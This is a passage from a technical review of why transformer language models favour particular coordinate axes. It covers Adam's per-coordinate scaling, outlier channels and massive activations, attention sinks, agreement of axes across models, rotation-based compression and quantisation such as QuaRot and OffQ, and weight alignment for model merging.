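- A bound on the largest gradient entry predicts that global rotation should help, because it lowered that entry from 0.883 to 0.015 in the model trained with the usual axes.
- A block-diagonal Hessian would mean that weights of different neurons hardly affect one another's gradients. The entries outside the blocks are small, but there are so many of them that together they account for most of the change in the gradient.
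- The sum of the absolute values of the Hessian's entries rises under global rotation and falls in the coordinates of the singular vectors, as it should if smaller values help Adam. But it also rises under output-wise rotation, which does no harm.

When Maes and colleagues rotated one type of layer at a time, rotating the embedding did the most damage, followed by rotating the value matrices. Mixing entries within each token's row of the embedding did no noticeable damage, so the harm came from mixing different tokens. They suspect the cause is that some tokens occur far more often than others.

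### Adam and the vocabulary side of the embedding

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) argues that Adam's separate step sizes for different tokens cause the embedding vectors of language models to tend to cluster away from the origin. Let h be the final stream vector at some position and pᵢ the probability that the model gives to token i. The gradient for the unembedding vector of token i is pᵢh, or (pᵢ − 1)h if i is the correct token. The probabilities sum to one, so these gradients sum to zero.

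Under SGD, the average unembedding vector never moves because the updates to the tokens' vectors cancel. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. SGD moves their vectors by amounts proportional to 0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h, which sum to zero. Adam's first step instead moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down. Two of the three vectors move against h and only one moves with it, so the average shifts. On later steps, Adam uses larger step sizes for rare tokens because their squared-gradient averages are smaller.

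The fixed average is conserved because adding the same vector to every token's unembedding doesn't change the softmax output. Adam breaks this conservation law by giving tokens different step sizes. Coupled Adam restores it by averaging the second moment over all tokens, so that every token has the same step size in a given coordinate. This calculation leaves out the input side's contribution to the gradient in models with tied embeddings.

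Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared Adam and Coupled Adam in models of 125 to 760 million parameters, with three seeds for each setting. Under Adam, the length of the average embedding vector was 63 to 82 per cent of the average length of the individual vectors. Under Coupled Adam, it was 1 to 3 per cent. When the models were trained on 20 billion tokens, Coupled Adam also lowered the test loss at all three sizes, for example from 3.03 to 2.97 in the smallest model. With 5 billion tokens, the differences were smaller, and the largest model did slightly worse with Coupled Adam.

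This improvement is surprising because mixing tokens in the embedding, which should also make their step sizes more alike, slowed Adam down in experiments by Maes and colleagues. The amount of training may partly explain the difference, since Coupled Adam's advantage grew with the size of the dataset. Coupled Adam still keeps a separate squared-gradient average for every coordinate of the stream, so its updates depend on the stream's axes and it does not remedy outlier channels.

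## Measurements of trained language models

Few groups can afford to retrain a very large model to test one suspected cause of its preferred axes. Measuring a trained model is much cheaper, and it shows where the large values are, which tokens they affect, and whether separately trained models use their axes in the same way. It reveals less about causes, because most developers use Adam, learned gains and softmax attention together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

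### Outlier channels and massive activations

Dettmers and colleagues drew attention to outlier channels in 2022, while trying to run language models in 8-bit arithmetic. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) report in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* that rounding every value to 8 bits greatly reduces accuracy, and that Dettmers and colleagues avoided this loss by handling the outliers separately at higher precision. These outliers appear in the same channels whatever the input.

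In 2024, Sun and colleagues described a more extreme pattern they called massive activations. These are single values above 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median. They occur in a few channels and at only a few tokens, usually the first token or a punctuation mark.

Massive activations and outlier channels can overlap. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that in Qwen3-235B-A22B, channels 1806 and 1423 both exceed 1,000 at the first token, and channel 1423 is also unusually large at most other tokens. But outlier channels can exist without massive activations. In Qwen3-Next, whose attention layers have a learned gate, no value in the residual stream exceeds 38.5, yet channel 1572 is consistently larger than the others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose softmax has a learned parameter that can absorb surplus attention, also has outlier channels but no massive activations.

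Some summary statistics don't capture this difference. A channel that equals 1,000 at one token in a thousand and 1 at the rest has a root mean square of 31.6, the same as a channel that equals 31.6 at every token. He and colleagues compute a version of kurtosis from each channel's root mean square, so it doesn't distinguish between these two channels.

The weights show the same concentration on particular channels. According to *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), channel 1512 of LLaMA-2-7B stands out in the attention output matrices of all 32 layers, and channel 2533 in all 32 query matrices. This fits Elhage and colleagues' inference that outliers depend on many layers using the same axes.

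### Where massive activations first appear

Raman and colleagues traced massive activations through Llama, Qwen and GPT-2 models. The values first appear in an early MLP, and the residual connections carry them through the middle layers. The last layers cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, channel 788 receives about −300.5 at the first token in an early layer and +299.75 in the last one. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer.

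When Raman and colleagues zeroed the massive values in the MLP's output to the residual stream, the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.9 to more than 21,000. When they zeroed the large values one step earlier, before the MLP's second matrix, it rose only to 7.1. They conclude that one can safely remove most massive activations at this earlier step. But they also report that removing them there stops the massive values in the output from forming, which is hard to reconcile with the damage from zeroing those values directly.

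Knowing which layer produces the large values does not explain why they line up with the axes. An MLP neuron with activation h adds h times its row of output weights to the stream. A very large h makes the added vector long, but the vector is concentrated in one or two channels only if the row is. Adam rescales the updates to that row entry by entry, so it could still explain the alignment if the large values originate in an MLP.

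### Explanations that do not involve Adam

One explanation for very large values is that they help create attention sinks, the tokens that receive attention a head does not need to place elsewhere. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how normalisation makes a token with a massive activation a suitable sink. Suppose a stream vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. RMSNorm makes the large coordinate about 64 and the others about 0.06. The result is nearly the same whatever the token means, so a head can learn a key that always attracts surplus attention. There is good evidence for this explanation of massive activations, because Sun and colleagues found that they do not form when the model has explicit learned biases that serve the same purpose. The evidence does not extend to outlier channels, which remain in GPT-OSS.

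Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose a benefit during training. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients add up there. With g_x for the gradient at the input of a normalisation layer and g_y for the gradient at its output,

‖g_x‖ ≤ (largest gain) · ‖g_y‖ / RMS(x)

so a long vector at the sink token reduces the gradient that passes through. A modification that weakens gradients on the path through the values suppressed massive activations but left the attention sinks in place.

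McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested the inverse relation by setting individual large channels to zero in a 51-million-parameter model. The product of ‖g_x‖ and RMS(x) stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the largest channel changed the root mean square by only about 5 per cent, so no single channel controlled the gradient. A rotation would leave the root mean square unchanged, so this mechanism creates pressure for the sink's vector to be long but not for it to align with an axis.

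*A Unified View* offers an explanation for outlier channels that depends on the axes. RMSNorm maps (1, 1, 1, 1) to itself, but if the first coordinate is 10, the other three shrink to 0.20. One large channel can therefore control the strength of all the others, and a small gain on that channel can then suppress it in the output. The trained gains in a 24-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. Channel 304 was large at every token and its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed close to one. A long component in any direction would shrink the other coordinates equally well, but a single gain can suppress it only if it lies on an axis.

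Further evidence comes from training runs with 2-billion-parameter models, each on 120 billion tokens. The table shows how some of the changes affected the largest activation and the final loss.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Sigmoid gate in the MLP | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Attention without softmax | 510 | 1.933 |
| Fixed-form function in place of normalisation | 73 | 2.216 |
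| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention and learned scales before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and gated normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

The fixed-form function acts on each coordinate separately, so no channel can rescale another. It nearly eliminated the outliers but raised the loss considerably. Adding learned scales before RMSNorm let the model create the large value inside the normalisation layer instead of in the residual stream, and the loss fell slightly. Capping activations at 100 made training diverge, at least without gated attention.

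In a gated MLP (second row of the table), the product of the two sets of hidden values grows with the square of the input when their weights point in similar directions. Dong and colleagues found that these weights became steadily more aligned during training. A sigmoid gate limits the product's growth because the gate's output cannot exceed one.

These runs all used Adam, so training with Adam doesn't always produce activations in the thousands. But the table reports the largest value, which also falls when a whole vector gets shorter without becoming more evenly spread across the axes, so it can't be used to tell how much each change reduced the alignment with the axes. Per-channel gains aren't necessary for that alignment, since Elhage and colleagues, among others, found outliers in models without them.

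Researchers disagree about gains partly because they measure at different places. Raman and colleagues, who attribute channel outliers to normalisation, illustrate them in the inputs to the query, key and value matrices. The gains have already multiplied each channel by that point, so they can create outliers there that are absent from the residual stream.

### How training settles on particular channels

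If Adam causes the alignment, the large channels should differ between random seeds, because Adam treats all the axes alike. McClendon and colleagues found such differences in Pythia, a set of language models with public training checkpoints. Three versions of the 410-million-parameter model, trained from different seeds, shared none of their three largest channels at the sink token.

In one of these runs, the three channels that ended up largest were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Dong and colleagues saw a similar change from drifting outliers to fixed channels. The top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length kept growing after their positions had settled, from 55 per cent at step 16,000 to 99 per cent at step 143,000.

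Weight decay limits how large the activations grow. McClendon and colleagues continued training their own model from a checkpoint near the peak. The median activation at the sink kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11 per cent with it, even at a constant learning rate. Across runs with different weight decay λ, the peak of the largest activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling λ roughly halved the peak. They attribute this to a push from the optimiser that weakens as the channel grows. If the push is c/m for a channel of size m and decay pulls back with strength λm, the two balance at m = √(c/λ).

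Adam's steps have a roughly fixed length, so the balance between perpendicular steps and weight decay would by itself make the final length of the weights proportional to 1/√λ. This scaling therefore does not show that the loss favours large channels. The balance also does not explain the later decline in the largest channel's activation. In the standard run, the weights that write to this channel kept growing while its activation fell, and McClendon and colleagues did not establish why.

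They also compared weight decay with the gradient's pull on the weights behind each large channel. In Pythia, the raw pull was about 0.0001 per unit of weight, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam divided the gradient by its typical size, the pull stayed near zero on random channels but exceeded 0.01 on the large ones. Adam's rescaling is therefore important for keeping these channels large. But a single divisor shared by all weights would also enlarge small gradients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving each weight its own divisor. The pull also did not distinguish the channels that survived from those that later collapsed.

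### Agreement between models on single axes

Outlier channels involve only a few coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) examine whether the other axes carry meaning too. They tested whether a model's native axes, the ones in which it stores its activations, match other sets of measurements better than randomly rotated axes do. They studied 12 models of up to 3 billion parameters from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and the non-transformer Mamba.

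The procedure compares two models by recording each model's residual stream on 627 sentences and averaging it over the tokens of each sentence. It matches each coordinate of one model to the coordinate of the other that correlates with it most strongly on one part of the sentences. The score is the correlation of these pairs on held-out sentences, averaged over all coordinates. Positive and negative correlations both count, and coordinates can match regardless of their position, so the score does not depend on the order or signs of the axes.

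Next, de Varda and colleagues rotated one model's axes by a fraction α of a random rotation Q, using the matrix Qᵅ, where α = 0 leaves the native axes unchanged and α = 1 applies the full rotation. This preserves the distances between sentences but can change how the two models' coordinates match. Suppose both models have two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, a and b, so that the native score is 1. Rotating the first model's axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, each of which has a correlation of only 0.71 in absolute value with a or b. If the native coordinates had already been arbitrary mixtures, a further rotation would have made no difference on average.

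Pythia-160M was compared with the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. The average score was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference of 0.021 is small, but the native score was higher for all 12 pairs. The two Pythia-160M models had the highest native score, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture therefore increased overall similarity but not the advantage of the native axes.

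The second target was brain activity, which an fMRI scanner recorded in the language areas of nine people as they read the sentences in two experiments. The scans divided these areas into small volumes called voxels. In the voxels with the most repeatable responses, the score was 0.065 with native axes and 0.054 with random ones in one experiment, and 0.071 and 0.052 in the other. Native axes scored higher than random ones for all 12 models in both experiments.

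The third target was a set of linguistic features. For each feature, de Varda and colleagues chose the single coordinate that best predicted it. They also searched for the rotation with the highest score on training data and tested it on held-out data.

| Feature | Native minus random | Models with an advantage | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
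| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Correct word categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

The best rotation did better than the native axes for every model on every target. For the brain data, using all the language voxels, the scores for random, native and best axes were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. In both experiments, the native score was about a third of the way from the random score to the best. De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical" because they do better than random axes but worse than the best rotation.

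The linguistic features are the weakest evidence of a shortfall from the optimum. They comprise 23 quantities, while the models have hundreds or thousands of axes. If the directions of these quantities are nearly perpendicular, a rotation can align one axis with each and leave most axes unconstrained. A single rotation fitted to all the features at once did about as well as separate rotations. A high best score on these features therefore mainly shows that a linear combination of coordinates can predict the feature. Matching another model is a harder test because all of its coordinates must be matched at once.

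The native axes also allow sparser readouts. De Varda and colleagues fitted a linear predictor for each feature and computed the kurtosis of its weights across coordinates. In every model, the weights were more concentrated on a few coordinates with native axes than with randomly rotated ones. De Varda and colleagues suggest that using separate coordinates for different features could reduce interference between them, but they did not test this.

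To see when the agreement develops, they compared pairs of Pythia models from different seeds at 29 checkpoints and five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The native axes' advantage averaged 0.003 before training (not distinguishable from zero) and 0.014 at the end. It grew at all five sizes, mostly after about step 30,000. An architectural cause already present in untrained networks can therefore explain at most a small part of the final advantage.

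### Why shared axes need a further cause

Heavy tails and agreement between models are separate findings. The coordinates that produce a high kurtosis could encode unrelated things in different models. Each axis could also encode exactly the same thing in two models even if every coordinate were Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. The matching score is based on correlations, which do not change when a coordinate is multiplied by 100.

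The timing also differs. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the set of largest channels settled by step 4,000, long before most of the growth in agreement. This comparison is only suggestive, because the gap between these channels and the rest kept widening until the end of training. Outliers may also affect the matching. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token and some final tokens because the enormous values at those tokens inflated the results. Repeating the analysis without the outlier channels would show whether the agreement holds across the remaining coordinates.

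Adam can explain why axes differ from other directions, as in the small transformer whose outliers disappeared under SGD. But its update rule treats every coordinate of the stream alike and contains nothing about grammar or word meaning. If models trained from two seeds encode similar information on single axes, something they share, such as the data or another part of the architecture, must influence what an axis encodes. The brain results also require such a shared influence, since the brain was not trained with Adam.

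De Varda and colleagues conjecture that the stream's axes come from the MLPs. Each coordinate of an MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activations. If a few neurons have much larger weights than the rest, the coordinate responds to roughly the same inputs as those neurons. Separate models with similar neurons would then have similar stream coordinates. Adam may contribute because it rescales each weight's updates separately.

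*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect similar neurons in different networks. It considers two networks whose activations are related by a linear map plus an offset, both before and after an activation function. Each ReLU neuron bends the network's response where its input crosses zero, and such a map cannot remove the bend. So every neuron whose bend affects the next layer must have a counterpart in the other network. If a task requires at least 800 neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 80 per cent of that layer's axes must match. The theorem doesn't apply to the residual stream, which has no activation function of its own.

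The conjecture remains untested. One could check whether stream coordinates that match across models receive their input from neurons that also match. One could also measure agreement in models trained with OrthoAdam or Muon to see whether the agreement depends on Adam's axes. Mamba complicates the conjecture because it shows the same overall pattern but has no separate MLP layers, so inheritance would have to come from the activation functions inside its blocks.

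### Directions that are special for their content

Some directions may be important because of what they represent, even if they do not lie along an axis. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) argues that the unembedding vector of the token a model predicts is a "privileged anchor" for the rest of the residual stream. This direction changes with the predicted token and rotates with the stream, so it could be special even in a network with no preferred axes.

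Guda removed this direction from the stream and sorted the remaining directions by how much the activations vary along them across prompts. In ten instruction-tuned models, Guda then scrambled groups of directions at every step of text generation. Scrambling the few directions with the most variance changed the output at the first or second token on average. Scrambling the next group changed it after about six tokens, and scrambling a random group of 12 directions changed it after about 23 tokens.

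The special role of the prediction direction is much less certain. This direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions with the most variance, which Guda finds striking. However, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular, so these angles are slightly smaller than chance would give. Removing a direction at such an angle hardly changes the others, so the scrambled groups may be almost the same as those from an ordinary ranking by variance. Scrambling high-variance directions disturbs the stream more, which could by itself explain the earlier changes in the text.

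Guda also compares the geometry with a ranking by variance alone. For simple prompts, that ranking reproduced about 80 per cent of the trend in one measure, but only 46 per cent for the most varied prompts. This supports the view that the prediction direction plays some role, but Guda acknowledges that the comparison did not include a version anchored on other tokens.

The network's function also does not fully determine the prediction direction. Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding changes every prediction direction but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Experiments with Coupled Adam showed that this shared component can be large after training with Adam. If subtracting the average unembedding vector makes a result disappear, that result would be a property of the shared component and not of the prediction.

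## Rotating, merging and interpreting trained weights

The native axes of a trained model carry some information, but the network can compute the same function in other axes. If you fold the normalisation gains into the adjacent weight matrices and then rotate the residual stream, you get a model with different weights and the same outputs. Engineers use such rotations to compress models. Because many sets of weights give the same outputs, people can also make errors when they compare the weights of two models or interpret a single weight.

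### Deleting directions from the stream

*SliceGPT* makes a model narrower by removing coordinates from the residual stream. In the native axes, removing any coordinate may harm the model. Suppose a stream has two coordinates, each with variance 1, with a correlation of 0.98. Deleting either one removes half of the total variance. After a 45-degree rotation, the variances are 1.98 and 0.02, so deleting the second coordinate removes only 1 per cent.

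The method therefore rotates the stream onto its principal directions, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of stream vectors from sample text. The coordinates are then in order of decreasing variance, and no other rotation leaves less variance in the last k. The rotation doesn't change the outputs, but the next step does. It deletes the last k coordinates, along with the matching columns of the embedding and writing matrices and the matching rows of the reading matrices.

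The principal directions differ between layers, so *SliceGPT* gives each block its own rotation. The conversion matrices in the residual connections offset a good part of the saving. A block of Llama-2-7B has about 202 million weights, all in matrices that read from or write to the residual stream, so deleting a quarter of the stream's 4,096 coordinates removes 51 million of them. Two conversion matrices of 3,072 × 3,072 add 19 million back, and the block shrinks by 16 per cent instead of 25. A single rotation for the whole model would need no conversion but would fit each layer less well.

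Low variance also doesn't guarantee that a direction is unimportant, because a later layer can apply a large weight to a coordinate that hardly varies. The principal directions depend only on the activations, not on the later layer's weights.

### Rotating before rounding

*QuaRot* keeps every coordinate but stores it in 4 bits. In a simple 4-bit scheme, the computer sets a rounding step equal to one seventh of the vector's largest absolute value. It divides each entry by the step, rounds to a whole number between −7 and 7, and multiplies by the step again when it needs the values. For the vector (70, 4, −3, 2), the step is 10 and the result is (70, 0, 0, 0), so the three smaller values are lost.

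*QuaRot* first multiplies the vector by a Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. For four coordinates, one such matrix is ½ times the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). It turns the vector into (36.5, 30.5, 37.5, 35.5), so the rounding step falls to 5.4. Rounding this and rotating back gives (72.3, 2.7, −2.7, 2.7). The small values no longer round to zero and have the right signs, and the total squared error falls from 29 to 7.7. A random rotation would spread the large value similarly, but applying it takes d² operations, while a Hadamard matrix takes about d log₂ d. *QuaRot* also flips signs at random.

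How the rotation enters the model depends on what stands next to each set of coordinates:

- In the residual stream, the rotation goes into the weights, so it costs nothing when the model runs.
- For the values in each attention head, one Hadamard matrix goes into the value matrix and its inverse into the output matrix. A further step at run time mixes the heads with one another.
- RoPE acts on the queries and keys after their weight matrices, so the model has to rotate both at run time, after RoPE. The two rotations cancel in the dot product.
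- In the MLP, the model applies a Hadamard matrix after the activation function at run time, and the second weight matrix contains the inverse.

For Llama-2-70B, these changes to the weights take five minutes. Rounding the weights with GPTQ, an existing method, takes another two hours. The table compares average scores on six benchmarks for the original models and for versions that store all weights, activations, keys and values in 4 bits.

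| Model | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, 4-bit | Score, 16-bit | Score, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 6.10 | 69.82 | 65.64 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.88 | 5.40 | 72.59 | 69.79 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.79 | 77.07 | 75.98 |

An earlier method, QUIK, had a high perplexity of 8.87 on the 7B model, even though it kept 256 outlier channels at higher precision. At 8 bits, *QuaRot* barely raises perplexity, which is 5.50 on the same model.

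### Where rotation is not enough

A rotation can spread an outlier over many coordinates, but it does not change the vector's length. In a stream 4,096 coordinates wide, a Hadamard matrix turns one value of 1,000 into values of about 16 in magnitude in every coordinate. If the other values were around 1, the 4-bit rounding step after rotation is still larger than 2, which is too coarse to represent them accurately.

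Wang, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *OffQ*, report that at 4 bits *QuaRot* raises the perplexity of Qwen 2.5-7B from 6.8 to 4,036, but that of the 14B version only from 5.3 to 6.8. The attention layers of these models have bias terms that skew the keys and create outliers there, in addition to those in the residual stream. These biases may explain the 7B model's failure, although the comparison does not test them separately.

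Several later methods build on the rotation. SpinQuant and KurTail train the rotation instead of drawing it at random, and KurTail uses kurtosis as its objective. OSTQuant adds a scale for each channel, and ResQ keeps an eighth of the channels at higher precision.

OffQ uses the fact that the largest outliers in a model share nearly the same direction across layers and tokens. To find this direction, it takes the most extreme token from each sample sequence and computes the principal directions of those tokens alone. It rotates the leading direction onto one coordinate, then applies a Hadamard matrix whose first row contains only plus signs. The outlier then adds the same amount to every coordinate, which the rounding scheme can subtract as a shared offset.

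The four-number example happens to have this form. The rotated values all lie between 30.5 and 37.5, and 16 levels spread over that range are less than 0.5 apart, so the rounding error in each value is at most about 0.25. With *QuaRot*'s random signs, some coordinates would be near 36 and others near −36, so no single offset could remove both.

The table gives results at 4 bits. The Llama 3 figures are perplexities (lower is better), and the Qwen figures are average scores on eight benchmarks (higher is better).

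| Method | Llama 3-8B | Llama 3-70B | Qwen 2.5-7B (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 6.1 | 2.9 | 68.45 |
| GPTQ without rotation | 166.3 | 11,655 | 34.85 |
| QuaRot | 7.8 | 5.7 | 38.36 |
| SpinQuant | 7.4 | 6.2 | – |
| KurTail | 7.2 | 4.2 | – |
| OSTQuant | 7.29 | 4.01 | – |
| ResQ | 7.1 | 4.1 | 65.29 |
| OffQ | 6.98 | 3.88 | 66.16 |

OffQ's lead over the other methods comes partly from the offset and partly from quantising activations in smaller groups. It gives every group of 128 activations its own scale and offset, which brings the average to 4.25 bits, while the others use one scale for each token. On Llama-2-7B, using groups of 128 lowers *QuaRot*'s perplexity from 6.10 to 5.93, about halfway to OffQ's 5.77.

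Rounding and pruning treat each coordinate separately, so how much they damage a model depends on the axes used to express its weights, even though the choice of axes doesn't change the function the model computes. For ordinary models, the native axes are a poor choice for both operations.

### Why raw distances and averages mislead

Suppose a model multiplies its input by uv. One copy has u = 3 and v = 2, and another has u = −3 and v = −2. Both multiply the input by 6, but their weights are 7.2 apart, and averaging the weights gives a model that always outputs zero. The same thing happens with large matrices. A random rotation moves a weight matrix by about 1.4 times its norm, which is as far as it would be from an unrelated matrix of the same norm.

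Researchers who want to merge two models, or find out how similar they are, therefore need to align them first. A common test is the loss barrier between weights θ_A and θ_B, which is the largest value over λ between 0 and 1 of

L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)]

The loss barrier between two models is how far the loss rises above their own losses on the straight line between their weights. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected. Alignment replaces one model with an equivalent copy whose weights are closer to the other's. Since the copy computes the same function, alignment cannot improve either model, but it can lower the barrier between them.

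Matching the MLP neurons of two models requires a permutation. A program computes the dot product of the weights for every pair of neurons, one from each model, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total dot product. The Hungarian algorithm can find this pairing exactly for a single layer.

The residual stream needs a rotation. Let A and B contain the weights of the two models that face the stream, with one column per stream coordinate. The task is to find the rotation O that makes ‖A − BO‖² as small as possible. Since a rotation doesn't change the norm of B,

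‖A − BO‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, BO⟩

so the best O gives the largest dot product between A and BO. If BᵀA has singular value decomposition PΣSᵀ, this rotation is O = PSᵀ, and the dot product equals the sum of the singular values in Σ. This is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If B is an exact rotated copy of A and has full rank, the formula recovers the rotation and the distance falls to zero.

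### What alignment achieves

Theus and colleagues combine these steps to align transformers trained from different random seeds. They use one rotation for the whole residual stream and a permutation for the neurons of each MLP. To match attention heads, they compare the query-key and value-output products, which do not depend on the coordinates inside a head. The best permutation in one layer depends on the choices in the others, so they improve one layer at a time.

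This procedure, weight matching, uses only the weights. A second version, learned matching, starts from the weight-matching result and adjusts the rotation and permutations by gradient descent to reduce the merged model's loss on training data. The table gives loss barriers for two small architectures, a vision transformer (stream width 256) and a GPT-2 model (width 512).

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
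|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, stream permuted only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The barrier disappeared for the vision models. For GPT-2, a barrier of 0.41 remained, so the perplexity at the worst point on the line is about 1.5 times what the two models' own losses would give, compared with about 77 times without alignment. Even with alignment, the increase is too large for a useful merged model.

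The row for a permuted stream gives some evidence on whether separate models share the same axes. If their axes differed only in order, permuting the stream would have removed the whole barrier. The barrier fell by 73 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64 per cent for GPT-2, which is consistent with axes that match only in part, but some of this reduction came from permuting heads and neurons. The test also did not allow individual coordinates of the stream to change sign, although Adam treats sign flips and reorderings alike, so it may underestimate how well the axes match.

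The rotation that weight matching found had eigenvalues spread evenly around the unit circle, which Theus and colleagues took as a sign that it was largely arbitrary. However, a typical permutation of many coordinates also has eigenvalues spread around the circle, so this spread does not show that the rotation mixes coordinates. Learned matching hardly changed the permutations and corrected the rotation only slightly, mostly by angles of less than 45 degrees. Weight matching had therefore already found most of the alignment without data.

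Models of different widths can be aligned too, because a narrow stream fits inside a wider one without changing the function the model computes. Theus and colleagues tried this with vision transformers of width 256 and 512. The loss still rose along the part of the line between the two models that was closer to the smaller one, but not along the part closer to the larger one.

### Rotations inside attention heads

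Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, align the coordinates inside each attention head instead of those of the residual stream. For each head, they solve one Procrustes problem for the queries and keys and another for the values and outputs. The formula for solving them is fast enough that aligning two models takes less than four seconds.

Zhang and colleagues search only among rotations, although a head without RoPE allows any invertible change of coordinates. Rotations may be enough because of the balance between factors. If two heads have the same query-key product UVᵀ and full-rank factors with UᵀU = VᵀV, their factors can differ only by a rotation. Weight decay pushes the factors towards this balance, though with Adam they may not reach it exactly. When the search also allowed one matrix to be scaled up and the other down, the best scale factor was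 usually close to 1 and the merged models hardly changed.

They measured task performance instead of loss barriers. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned copies of a pretrained language model on different datasets and averaged them in pairs. With RoBERTa, alignment didn't change the average score for recognising emotions (35.87) or finding names in text (60.88). With the larger DeBERTa, alignment raised the score for finding names from 27.54 to 31.31. When they merged the name-finding models and tested them on an unfamiliar dataset, alignment raised the score from 10.80 to 23.30. They suggest that larger models have more room to move apart, but the experiment compares only two models, which also differ in design.

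Alignment raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the average of two pretrained vision transformers from 7.60 to 10.22 per cent, which is close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. A likely reason is that the method does not align the residual stream. It compares two heads by the weights they apply to each stream coordinate, which means little if the two models use different coordinates.

### When alignment is unnecessary

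The RoBERTa result is expected for copies of one model. They start with the same coordinates and have little time to diverge during short fine-tuning, so alignment finds a rotation close to the identity. Sharing only the beginning of training can also help. In Singh's twin experiments, averaging aligned twins raised the loss slightly unless they had shared the first few hundred training steps.

Even if two models have a common origin, averaging their weights doesn't work once someone has rotated one of them. For example, a model that *QuaRot* has rotated to prepare it for rounding computes the same function as the original, but averaging the two would produce a broken model. Two models can therefore have the same architecture and outputs and still be incompatible for merging.

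### What a single weight means

In a matrix W_in that reads from the stream, the entry in row i and column j is the weight that neuron j gives to stream coordinate i. Neuron j is fixed because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, but coordinate i depends on the choice of basis for the stream. Rotating that basis by R gives an equivalent model with RᵀW_in in place of W_in and a different number in the same position. Single entries of the embedding and of the writing matrices also change under this rotation.

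Multiplying out the stream removes the problem. If one layer writes with W_out and a later one reads with W_in, the rotated model has

(W_out R)(RᵀW_in) = W_out W_in

so the direct connection from each neuron in the first layer to each neuron in the second is the same in both models. The embedding-to-unembedding product EU is also unchanged, and so is EW_V W_O U, which describes how attending to one token through a given head affects the score of every other token. In a model with gains, one has to fold them first.

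The products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O do not depend on the coordinates inside a head, but their rows and columns still correspond to coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream by R turns such a product M into RᵀMR, which changes the entries of M but not its singular values. Theus and colleagues include this rotation when they compare heads.

A model with two tokens and a stream of width 2 shows the difference. One head's value-output product reads the first coordinate and writes twice its value back to the same coordinate. We rotate the stream with the matrix whose rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

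| Quantity | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the embedding E | (5, 0), (0, 5) | (3, 4), (−4, 3) |
| Rows of M = W_V W_O | (2, 0), (0, 0) | (0.72, 0.96), (0.96, 1.28) |
| Singular values of M | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Rows of the unembedding U | (1, 3), (2, 1) | (−1, 1), (2, 3) |
| Rows of EMU | (10, 30), (0, 0) | (10, 30), (0, 0) |

M has one nonzero entry in the original model, but all four entries are nonzero in the rotated model. The rotation leaves the rank of one and the head's map between tokens unchanged. The sparsity in the original model therefore depends on the coordinates, and does not show that the head handles a single isolated variable.

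The singular values of W_V or W_O alone are less informative than those of their product. For example, W_V could be the column (1, 0) and W_O the row (2, 0), or they could be (4, 0) and (0.5, 0). The product is the same, but the singular value of W_V is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

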